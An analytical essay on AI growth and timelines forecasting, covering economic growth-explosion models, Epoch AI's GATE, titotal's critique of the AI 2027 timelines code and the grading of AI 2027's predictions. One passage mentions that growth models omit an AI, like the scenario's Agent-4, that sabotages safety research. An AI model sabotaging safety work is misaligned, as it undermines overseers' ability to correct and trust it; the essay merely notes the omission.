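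Economists call tasks like the third one weak links. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as people had in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive. Weak links also become relatively expensive, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Agriculture and manufacturing grew so productive that their prices fell and their share of the economy shrank, while spending shifted to services that had improved slowly.

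### When growth explodes

In their 2017 working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones derive conditions under which AI would make growth accelerate. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

| What AI automates | Elasticity of substitution | Result |
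|---|---|---|
| All production | Any | Type I, if technology keeps improving |
| All research | Any | Type II, if existing ideas make new ones easier to find |
| Part of production and research | Below 1 | No explosion, because human labour remains a weak link |
| Part of production and research | Exactly 1 | Type II, if the feedback is strong enough |
| Nothing | Above 1 in research | Explosion, because machines can already stand in for researchers |

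The last row is one reason economists usually assume an elasticity below 1. If it were higher, growth should explode even without AI.

For the fourth row, let $a$ be the share of production tasks that machines do and $b$ the share of research tasks. Let $s$ be the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output, and $\phi$ the percentage by which it speeds up the discovery of further ideas. Growth explodes if

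$$\frac{s}{1-a} \times \frac{b}{1-\phi} > 1$$

If machines do half the tasks in both production and research and $\phi$ is 0.5, the left side is $2s$, so $s$ has to exceed 0.5.

An explosion in this sense can be far in the future. In the simplest equation Aghion and colleagues use, suppose growth starts at 2% a year and 1% more ideas raises the growth rate by 0.5%. Output becomes infinite after 100 years, but growth is only 4% after 50 years. A reader who knows only that a model "explodes" can't tell whether anyone alive today would notice.

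Aghion and colleagues also explain how an intelligence explosion could fail to produce explosive economic growth. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If physical tasks are essential and intelligence can't improve them much, they limit output however clever the AI becomes. New ideas might also be harder to find, for both humans and AI.

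Economists' equations are compatible with very different forecasts. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario of a related paper by Jones. The essay argues that the figure should be at least 30%, because automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. Aghion and colleagues had treated the pace of automation as given, since they thought nobody knew enough to model it.

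### From investment to output and back

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes automation depend on computing power. It simulates the world economy in three modules, and the last feeds back into the first.

The first module turns investment in chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Chips also get disproportionately expensive if the world tries to add them quickly, because a chip factory takes around two years to build. The module also caps total computing power, based on how much heat the planet could get rid of.

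In this module, the input to research is money rather than researchers. Epoch AI's team argues that total spending becomes a better measure as AI takes over research from people. A more capable AI therefore speeds up AI research only by making the economy richer, which increases research spending. The loop at the centre of the model by Cunningham and colleagues is present only in this indirect form.

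At the default setting, doubling spending on chip research speeds up progress by only about 10%. Epoch AI's team got this number by multiplying estimates for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data, by a factor that converts money into research labour. The link between spending and progress therefore has an equation and an estimate from data, but the data describe a different technology.

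The second module uses effective compute to calculate which tasks are automated. It ranks all tasks by difficulty and takes the gap in effective compute between a starting threshold and full automation from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Once the largest training run passes the threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same share of tasks. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the value Davidson settled on, that share would be a quarter of the tasks people still did at the threshold. The number of "digital workers" on each task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to do one worker's worth of that task. Training and running AI use the same chips, so a bigger training run increases the range of tasks AI can do but leaves fewer digital workers while it is under way.

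The third module combines people, digital workers and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, into output. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, based on studies that put it between 0.45 and 0.87 for whole economies. With these defaults, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would at most double output if displaced workers stayed idle and nobody built more capital. If those workers moved to the other half of tasks instead, output could rise to at most about three times its original level. By default, workers move instantly and without retraining.

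A single imaginary decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner chooses the split that gives people the highest consumption over time, counting later consumption for less, and knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate each task.

### A fifth of the world's output

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists the model's growth forecast as 30% and its optimal AI investment for 2025 as about $25 trillion. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario. The table puts the OECD's estimate of what AI adds to growth at 0.25% to 0.6%, and one from the European Central Bank at 0.29%. All of these researchers write down their assumptions, but their estimates differ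 by a factor of about a hundred.

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes some of the model's default results as unrealistic, including that 20% of world output is set aside immediately. It attributes such results to the assumption that software alone can replace human labour in every task, when many tasks would also need robots. The gains otherwise arrive over roughly a decade.

The planner is another reason for the enormous investment. A company that pays for research usually captures only some of the benefit, because rivals learn from it, but the planner counts the whole benefit. Companies and investors also worry that automation might stall. To account for these problems, users can switch on one add-on that makes the planner underestimate the value of research and another that makes it uncertain how far automation will go. Users can also assume that displaced workers never find other tasks.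 Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that with all three changes, the world economy still grows by 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak, when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

The planner may account for the risk that automation will stall, but automation never stalls in the simulation. Every run assumes that enough effective compute will automate every task, so the model can't provide evidence that full automation is possible.

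Two other assumptions bias the model's results in opposite directions. The model has no limit on training data, which probably makes automation happen too early, and Epoch AI's team is particularly concerned about tasks that require physical experiments. The model also makes growth too slow by holding all technology outside AI constant, so AI never invents a better battery or drug.

The fixed list of tasks matters most for takeoff. It contains only things people do today, so AI in the simulation can't invent a new kind of work or do existing work in a way no human could. Once AI has automated the whole list, training a larger model has no further value. The simulation therefore describes the approach to human-level AI in detail but explains little about how AI would get far beyond that level.

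*GATE* presents itself mainly as a tool for exploring scenarios and for getting economists and AI researchers to argue about the same quantities. It also suggests that the planner's path might be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. The model is much better suited to the first purpose. Nobody invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, so the real economy left the default path in its first year. If the world economy doesn't grow by 23% in 2027, that will show that the planner's choices were a poor prediction of what investors would do, but not whether the automation equations are wrong.

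### Software, chips and money

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI does research directly and research in one sector helps research in others. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. If chips and research spending stay fixed, this condition reduces to the one for a software-only acceleration.

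Two feedback loops can together make progress accelerate even if each would die out alone. In an example with invented numbers, 1% better software speeds up the discovery of software improvements by 0.8%, and 1% better chips speeds up the discovery of chip improvements by 0.5%. These fall short of the threshold of 1 by 0.2 and 0.5, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.10. The sectors also affect each other: 1% better chips speeds up software discovery by 0.4%, and 1% better software speeds up chip discovery by 0.3%. The product of these cross-effects is 0.12, which is more than 0.10, so progress accelerates in both sectors. Aghion and colleagues derived a condition for ideas and capital that works the same way.

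In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The 5% is surprisingly little, given how much weak links limit output in the three-task economy. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This addresses the objection, but it makes the forecast depend on the speed of automation, which Jones and his critic also disagree about.

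Six years may also be too short to build many generations of chip factories. If a factory takes two years to build and each generation has to wait for the last, there is time for only three. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem with inferring an explosion from past growth rates. A thousand AI researchers working for a day may not achieve what one achieves in a thousand days, because some steps can't begin until others have finished.

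### Nordhaus's tests

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. If computers can easily replace other inputs, then as they get cheaper, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Consumers should also spend a growing share of their money on the products that computers make cheaper. If computers are poor substitutes, spending should shift towards whatever they can't do. Nordhaus concluded from the American data that the singularity was not near.

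Trammell and Korinek review the theory and reach a similar prediction. If machines could produce everything, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall.

The American record is mixed on these two tests. According to Jones, growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, whereas the theory predicts acceleration. Income shares fit the theory better, since Aghion and colleagues describe recent American experience as a high capital share with relatively slow growth. But they wrote that well before the current AI boom, so AI is unlikely to be the cause.

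Even a sharp fall in labour's share of income now would not prove that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. Labour's share also falls if companies face less competition and raise their profits. The AI boom could even lower it before AI automates much, by enriching the companies that sell chips. The interventionist question is what labour's share would have been if employers had no AI, and we can't answer it from a national total because there is no matching economy without AI to compare it with. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would come closer to an answer.

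In theory, labour's share of income is hard to use as a test of whether a singularity is near. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which automation approaches 100% of tasks, and labour still receives about two-thirds of income because the few remaining human tasks are essential and expensive. In a second simulation, labour's share stays constant for 150 years while growth keeps accelerating. In a third, bursts of automation alternate with pauses, which can produce a high capital share alongside slow growth. This closely resembles the recent American experience they describe, and it can happen without a singularity being near.

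Growth is the better test, because the models predict changes too large to miss. If good measurements showed that AI had automated 40% of tasks worldwide while the economy kept growing at its usual rate, that would be strong evidence against the link from automation to output in *GATE*. But slow growth today could mean that AI has automated few tasks so far, which is compatible with fast growth later. A software-only acceleration could also be well under way inside a few AI companies before it had any visible effect on national productivity.

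Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Much of the missing income is presumably profit, which would make labour's true share of income even lower than the official figure. A 2-point error would matter for a test that looks for 4% growth instead of 2%, but not for one that looks for 12%.

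Prices might give an earlier warning, since investors who expect very fast growth should change what they pay for assets and the interest they demand on loans. Epoch AI's team would like to test its model this way but can't yet, because the model's economy is run by a single planner and has no wages or interest rates.

### Visible equations and missing people

Writing out every step makes mistakes easier to find. The published proof that growth can explode with only partial automation had an error in its last step. Trammell noticed it and supplied a correct proof, so the result still holds. Nobody could correct the committee vote in *AI 2027* this way, because the story omits the steps from the members' beliefs to their votes.

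Growth models avoid this weakness mostly by leaving such decisions out. A user of *GATE* can cap the size of training runs or tax chips and see how much this delays automation, which is useful to a government considering either policy. But *GATE* doesn't model why a government would choose one. It also has no companies, so no one can race a rival or keep a powerful model secret. Its digital workers do whatever task the planner gives them. The equations don't include an AI that sabotages safety research, like Agent-4, or the time that developers might spend making sure their AI doesn't do so.

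The link from output back to investment has an exact equation but no mechanism. In reality, companies raise money, investors decide whether to believe them, and governments approve power plants. The planner replaces these decisions with a calculation that nobody performs, and one result is the $25 trillion. The point at which investors wake up in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is a guess, but it at least describes something investors might do.

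## Do the stated inputs produce the forecast?

Forecasters can publish every equation and parameter and still get their forecast mainly from something else, such as the shape of a curve or a date they already had in mind. *AI 2027* came with a timelines model of only about 300 lines of code. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through it and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Readers can use most of its objections to test other models with public code.

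The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The simpler of its two versions extends the trend in time horizons until they reach a required length. Eli Lifland set that length at ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Both gave roughly equal chances to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and to their version of "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then shortens the wait in both cases to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

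### Change the starting data

If a forecast comes from data, very different data should change it a lot. The superexponential curve starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. The second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for the first $n$ doublings is a geometric series:

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}$$

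As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. The formula doesn't include the initial horizon, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

The initial horizon only slightly affects how long it takes to reach a finite threshold. The table gives the time needed to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no help from AI in research.

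| Each doubling is shorter by | Infinite horizon after | Ten-year horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Ten-year horizon, starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Making today's AI 60 billion times less capable delays the milestone by more than 13 years with steady doublings, but by eight months with the 10% reduction.

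A Reddit user ran the published simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the simulation still gave a 5.8% chance of it arriving in 2025. The median did move to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs respond to the starting value as they should.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agrees that the model breaks with inputs like these but doesn't think it matters much. He argues that nobody believes AI's time horizon is a few nanoseconds, and that the superexponential effect should only begin once AI can do tasks that last minutes. That is a fair defence of using the model with a realistic starting point, but the test still shows that the date in the superexponential runs comes mostly from the 4.5 months and the 10%.

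METR's measurements give some support for the 4.5 months, but there is much less evidence for the 10%. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasters chose it because it seemed roughly reasonable. The original model treated it as certain, but Lifland's next revision, made before the critique appeared, allowed for uncertainty in it.

He does give reasons to expect some acceleration. AI should eventually outperform the best humans on tasks of any length, so its horizon should eventually become infinite. He also thinks later doublings need fewer new skills, since an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a 100-year task already has most of what it needs for a 500-year one. This is a causal claim, and it may be right, but it doesn't imply that the acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that the reduction is 10% rather than 3%. On the published curve, the horizon goes from 1,000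 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. It's hard to see what would cause that, because a company's chips, data and staff would barely change in that time, and the model accounts for faster research separately.

### Fit a rival curve

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters. One was a superexponential curve of the kind used in *AI 2027*, and the other accelerated more gently. They fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a few months.

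The data therefore can't determine the choice between them. titotal then listed six possible stories about the same measurements, some of which require an excuse for ignoring a few points.

| Story | Horizon of a month and a half | Horizon of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
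| The fast trend of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these. METR itself fitted only an exponential, and titotal thinks that was wise, since the full *AI 2027* model has at least nine parameters and 11 points can't determine that many.

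Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but he found the gentler one less plausible than his own. He also pointed out that his revised model, without any built-in acceleration, still gives more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz accepts that different curves fit and thinks this should make us more uncertain in both directions.

AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions, who fits the past equally well but gets an infinite horizon in 2045, has an equally legitimate forecast. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that most of them would extrapolate the same way, and agree on which level of it amounts to automated coding.

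The case for 2027 over 2031 depends on Lifland's argument about skills for long tasks, so critics should focus on that argument rather than on how closely the curve fits the points.

### Run the model backwards

A rule that describes how AI speeds up research should work for the past as well as the future. The *AI 2027* model starts with estimates of how much AI speeds up research today and how much it will once there is a superhuman coder. Between those two points, each equal step of progress multiplies the speed-up by the same factor. Nothing in the rule limits it to 2025 onwards, so titotal ran it backwards to 2022.

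The result was that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The forecasters had tried to include his estimate by setting today's speed-up to about 1.1. That doesn't work because the result depends on the ratio between the two dates, and the rule gives a value well below 1 for 2022. For the speed-up to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the superhuman coder could speed up research by only 17%, which would remove most of the feedback from the forecast.

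Mowshowitz calls the objection technically correct but asks how much it matters. AI might well have sped up research by only 10% between 2022 and 2025 and still help far more later, because a coding agent isn't much use until people can leave it to work alone. That seems plausible, but it implies a bend in the curve that the model doesn't include. Mowshowitz agrees that this part needed reworking.

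One reader suggested a simple fix, adding human-driven and AI-driven progress together and letting only the AI part grow exponentially. When the model is run backwards in time, the AI part shrinks to almost nothing and leaves the human part intact.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this one in December 2025, starts its simulation in the 2010s. According to Lifland on AXRP, the forecasters use that history to set how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This makes conflicts between the model and the past much easier to notice. The history is less of a check on the time-horizon curve, because Lifland says his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on past data. He gives some weight to fitting the past, but worries that treating the fit as evidence for that belief would be a bit like cheating.

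### Trace the data into the code

The forecasters preferred the second version of their model, which they called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. They fitted an S-shaped curve to AI's scores and projected when the scores would reach 1.5, an estimate of what the best human would score. The 80% interval for that date ran from early 2026 to early 2027.

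titotal looked for this calculation in the code and couldn't find it. The forecasters had typed in the date themselves. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The RE-Bench scores didn't enter the simulation at all.

titotal first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, because it seemed to leave the typed-in date out of its list of parameters. In fact the date was in a table that titotal had overlooked. A correction now apologises for the word "falsehood" but maintains that most readers would have assumed the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made clear that he and Jurkovic had adjusted the dates.

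He also defended the adjustment itself, because he strongly favours letting judgement modify a statistical fit. Mowshowitz agrees that this is sometimes the right method, although he thought Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early. The defence is reasonable but limited. A dataset can inform a forecaster without appearing in the code, but how well it supports the forecast then depends on how well the forecaster interpreted it. New RE-Bench scores, for example, would not have changed the simulation until someone entered a new date.

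The curve fit was a weaker target. If the ceiling of the S-curve is left free, the fit puts it at about 0.5, which would mean that AI had nearly stopped improving. Lifland replied that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, and he is surely right. He had guessed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that any value from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates. titotal points out that all those values are above the target score of 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the scores would never reach it. The sensitivity test was uninformative because it left out values that could have changed the answer.

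After RE-Bench, the model runs a shorter time-horizon calculation and then adds a series of gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work. In the forecasters' central estimates, the gaps take 24.5 months and the time-horizon step about 18, before any speed-up from AI. So more than half of that total comes from durations the forecasters estimated directly.

Tracing a number through the code can also reveal that it has two values. The calculation for one gap uses a time horizon that doubles every three months. But the model already uses that doubling time when AI masters RE-Bench, about eight doublings earlier. On the superexponential curve, the doubling time should have fallen to about 1.3 months by the time of the gap.

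Lifland accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. He said it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons.

### Ask which came first

Forecasters can also reach a conclusion first and then build a model that supports it. The history of the 2027 date is unusually well documented because the forecasters have published their past medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives these medians for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

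| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2027 | About 2050 | Kokotajlo had recently joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | First draft of the scenario |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Publication of *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | After the release of the AI Futures Model |

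Kokotajlo settled on 2027 more than a year before the first draft, and before METR had published the trend that the model extends. He later explained that the team set the story in 2027 because of his median. That median came from arguments about training AI to work on long tasks and a crude version of what became "benchmarks and gaps". The team then worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months.

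The supplements played different roles. The team finished much of the compute forecast early and used its numbers directly in the story. Agent-4's goals came from a list of hypotheses in the goals supplement. The team used a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model for the first practice scenario, and later work on takeoff helped set the order and spacing of the milestones. The timelines model served mainly to check and explain the date. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

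Early modelling results did help move Lifland's median from 2035 to 2032, though, and the argument behind "benchmarks and gaps" was Kokotajlo's main reason for moving his from 2027 to 2028. The team also considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this wouldn't change its implications. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 seem implausible.

That test was fairly easy to pass, because the distributions are so wide that a forecast has to shift a lot before any particular year becomes implausible. Lifland's revised models had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. A commenter compared the timelines model to a quick estimate a writer makes to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo called the comparison somewhat accurate but thought it undersold the work.

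Forecasters may also choose parameters that give the answer they expect. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. For the newer model, he estimated how much harder some task lengths are than others before he knew what those estimates would imply for the time-horizon curve. Other forecasters could easily adopt this precaution.

### Change the structure

Most forecasters express uncertainty by running a simulation thousands of times with different parameters. The spread of results doesn't account for errors in the equations. With median parameters and superexponential growth, the time-horizon version from April 2025 put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The December model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down this difference of about five years, in which the equations mattered more than the data.

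| Change | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years | Corrected mistakes and a different assumption |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year | New part of the mechanism |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year | New projections |
| Revised parameters, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year | New estimates, with 0.6 years from slower measured progress |

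About three of the five years came from changes to the mechanism. Only 0.6 years clearly came from new measurements of AI. The size of the shift also depends on the starting point. With exponential growth, the April model gave September 2028, which makes the total shift only three and a quarter years.

The largest change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The April model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find.

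The April model also included a large speed-up from AI well before the superhuman coder. Halfway to the superhuman coder in effective compute, the speed-up was halfway to its final value on a logarithmic scale, so a final speed-up of 5 would mean about 2.2 at the halfway point. The December model has much lower intermediate values. About half of that difference came from a bug and half from choosing a less optimistic curve.

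The spread of results from the April model was a very misleading guide to how uncertain it was. The December model gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder will arrive before the April model's median date. A better way to find this kind of uncertainty is to switch off one part of the mechanism at a time. titotal notes that in Lifland's original version of "benchmarks and gaps", removing AI's contribution to research moved the median by four years. That made the contribution an obvious place to look for errors.

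The forecasters' dates moved less than the model's. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland's date for the superhuman coder was already later than his models' estimates, so his forecast never came entirely from the published model.

In August 2026, the project added coding uplift and revenue to the model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the resulting dates as slightly earlier and the evidence behind them as noticeably better. A forecast that changes little under a new method deserves more trust than one that moves by five years, even though the same people chose the inputs for all the methods.

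Outsiders could find these problems only because the code was public. Peter Johnson contacted the team before titotal did, and Lifland credits him with pointing out issues in the timelines model. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland initially wrote that the critique wouldn't move his median significantly, then added that it might. In July 2025 he moved it from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

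He still defends publishing the original, which he considered the least bad timelines model available. He argues that publishing it made his reasoning transparent and gave others something to improve. He also thinks it would be a mistake to leave out causes that nobody has measured, because some of them matter a great deal. titotal doesn't object to rough models as an exercise, but thinks that *AI 2027* made a rough model look like rigorous research. Mowshowitz agrees that being the least bad isn't enough, but thinks this model was good enough to be useful. He concludes that the criticisms change "only the price", meaning the dates, and leave the basic argument intact.

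He is probably right about the basic argument. None of the tests shows that AI can't automate coding or that automated coding wouldn't speed up research. But the timelines model was meant to forecast dates, and it gave much less help than its graphs suggested to a reader who wanted to know whether 2027 was likely.

### A hidden link in Davidson's model

Structural assumptions can be hard to spot even when a website lets readers change every parameter. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, users set the effective compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the amount needed for 20% of tasks. A critic who read the code found that it uses the gap to calculate the requirements for easier tasks as well. If $R_{20}$ and $R_5$ are the amounts needed for 20% and 5% of tasks, and $G$ is the gap, then

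$$R_5 = \frac{R_{20}}{G^{2.5/7}}$$

With the default gap of 10,000, AI needs about 27 times less effective compute to automate 5% of tasks than to automate 20%. A user who decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but doesn't change their mind about the first 20%, would raise both the total requirement and the gap by a factor of 1,000. The code then cuts the effective compute needed to automate 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, so becoming more pessimistic about the hardest tasks makes the investment boom, which starts at 6% of tasks, arrive almost two and a half years earlier.

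After the critic rewrote a few lines to remove this link, the same change of mind doesn't move the investment boom, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. The critic doesn't claim the rewritten version is more realistic. Davidson suggested in response that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they may be close together below it too, which is a sensible reason for some link. But he had also written that he expected the gap between 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%. With his default settings, the code makes it only about half as wide in orders of magnitude.

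The critic also questions the model's result that, for a fixed total requirement, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner. The model gives this result if a user widens the gap and changes nothing else. But whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make AI's work a poorer substitute for what people still do. If the user widens the gap to 10 million, lowers the elasticity of substitution in research from about 0.67 to 0.44, and stops the model from trading training compute for running compute, full automation comes later. The result therefore depends on the causes of a slow takeoff being unrelated to the other causes of delay, and the website has no parameter for linking them.

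## Which observations along the way could prove a scenario wrong?

A critic can find mistakes in a model's code today, but a model with correct code can still be wrong about the world. To detect such errors before superintelligence arrives, forecasters need dated intermediate predictions that anyone can check.

Such a prediction needs a measure and a threshold as well as a date, because a vague claim that AI agents will "improve a lot" is hard to prove wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Bio Anchors*, predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

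The measure itself was imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have been below Cotra's 20th percentile or above her 80th. METR's tests contain too few long tasks to distinguish the newest models. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

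A useful prediction must also differ from the prediction of a rival view. titotal's six stories about time horizons differ widely, with dates for a horizon of a month and a half ranging from mid-2026 to never. But a month and a half is about 250 working hours, far more than METR can measure reliably, and mid-2026 passed without a measurement that could rule out any of the stories.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

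The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For the quantitative predictions, it compared the actual pace of change with the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was running at about 0.65 times the predicted pace. The table combines the main results with some from August.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
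|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the team had thought it began |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
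| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China's government | Merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

SWE-bench was the clearest miss, since scores rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. The uplift grade is less reliable, because both the prediction and the outcome are the team's own estimates. Uplift fell behind the prediction mainly because the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025. A randomised trial from that period gives the revision some support, as it found that experienced programmers took 20% longer with AI tools (METR, 2026).

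Some predictions were too vague to grade. For example, *AI 2027* says that companies would update their models "frequently", but a reader of the grading pointed out that it never says how often.

The overall figure also depends on how one combines the results. Averaging within categories first gives 0.58 to 0.66, but treating the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The team preferred categories because it was mostly unsure what AI could do with a given amount of compute. That is a good reason, but the choice still changes the dates. At 0.65, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 0.84, from roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028.

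In August, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the change may come from the choice of predictions. The team had dropped both the mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which were mostly hits. The largest error was now in public salience, where the team's chosen survey showed no progress. The team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look correct.

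### One measurement, two grades

In February, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which prediction is used. The higher figure compares it with a central run of the April 2025 timelines model, chosen from the runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The lower figure compares it with an erroneous curve on a graph the team had shared publicly. That curve hadn't come from the model and rose faster than the model's own curve. Readers who had seen only the graph would therefore conclude that AI was well behind schedule, even though running the model's code would show it was on time.

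Even the better grade is weak evidence on whether time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and AI doesn't help with research.

| After | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | About 5 working years |

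The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, and the two curves don't differ by that much until the third year. By then, both are far above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The part of the forecast that puts the superhuman coder in 2027 instead of several years later was therefore almost untested when the team gave it a grade of 1.04.

### Other scorecards

An independent observer has tracked 53 predictions from *AI 2027* and, after about a year, rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. For another 13, evidence was only starting to appear, and 9 were not yet testable. If confirmed, ahead and on-track predictions all count as successes, the success rate is 51% (27 of 53), or 87% (27 of 31) without the 22 that are still open.

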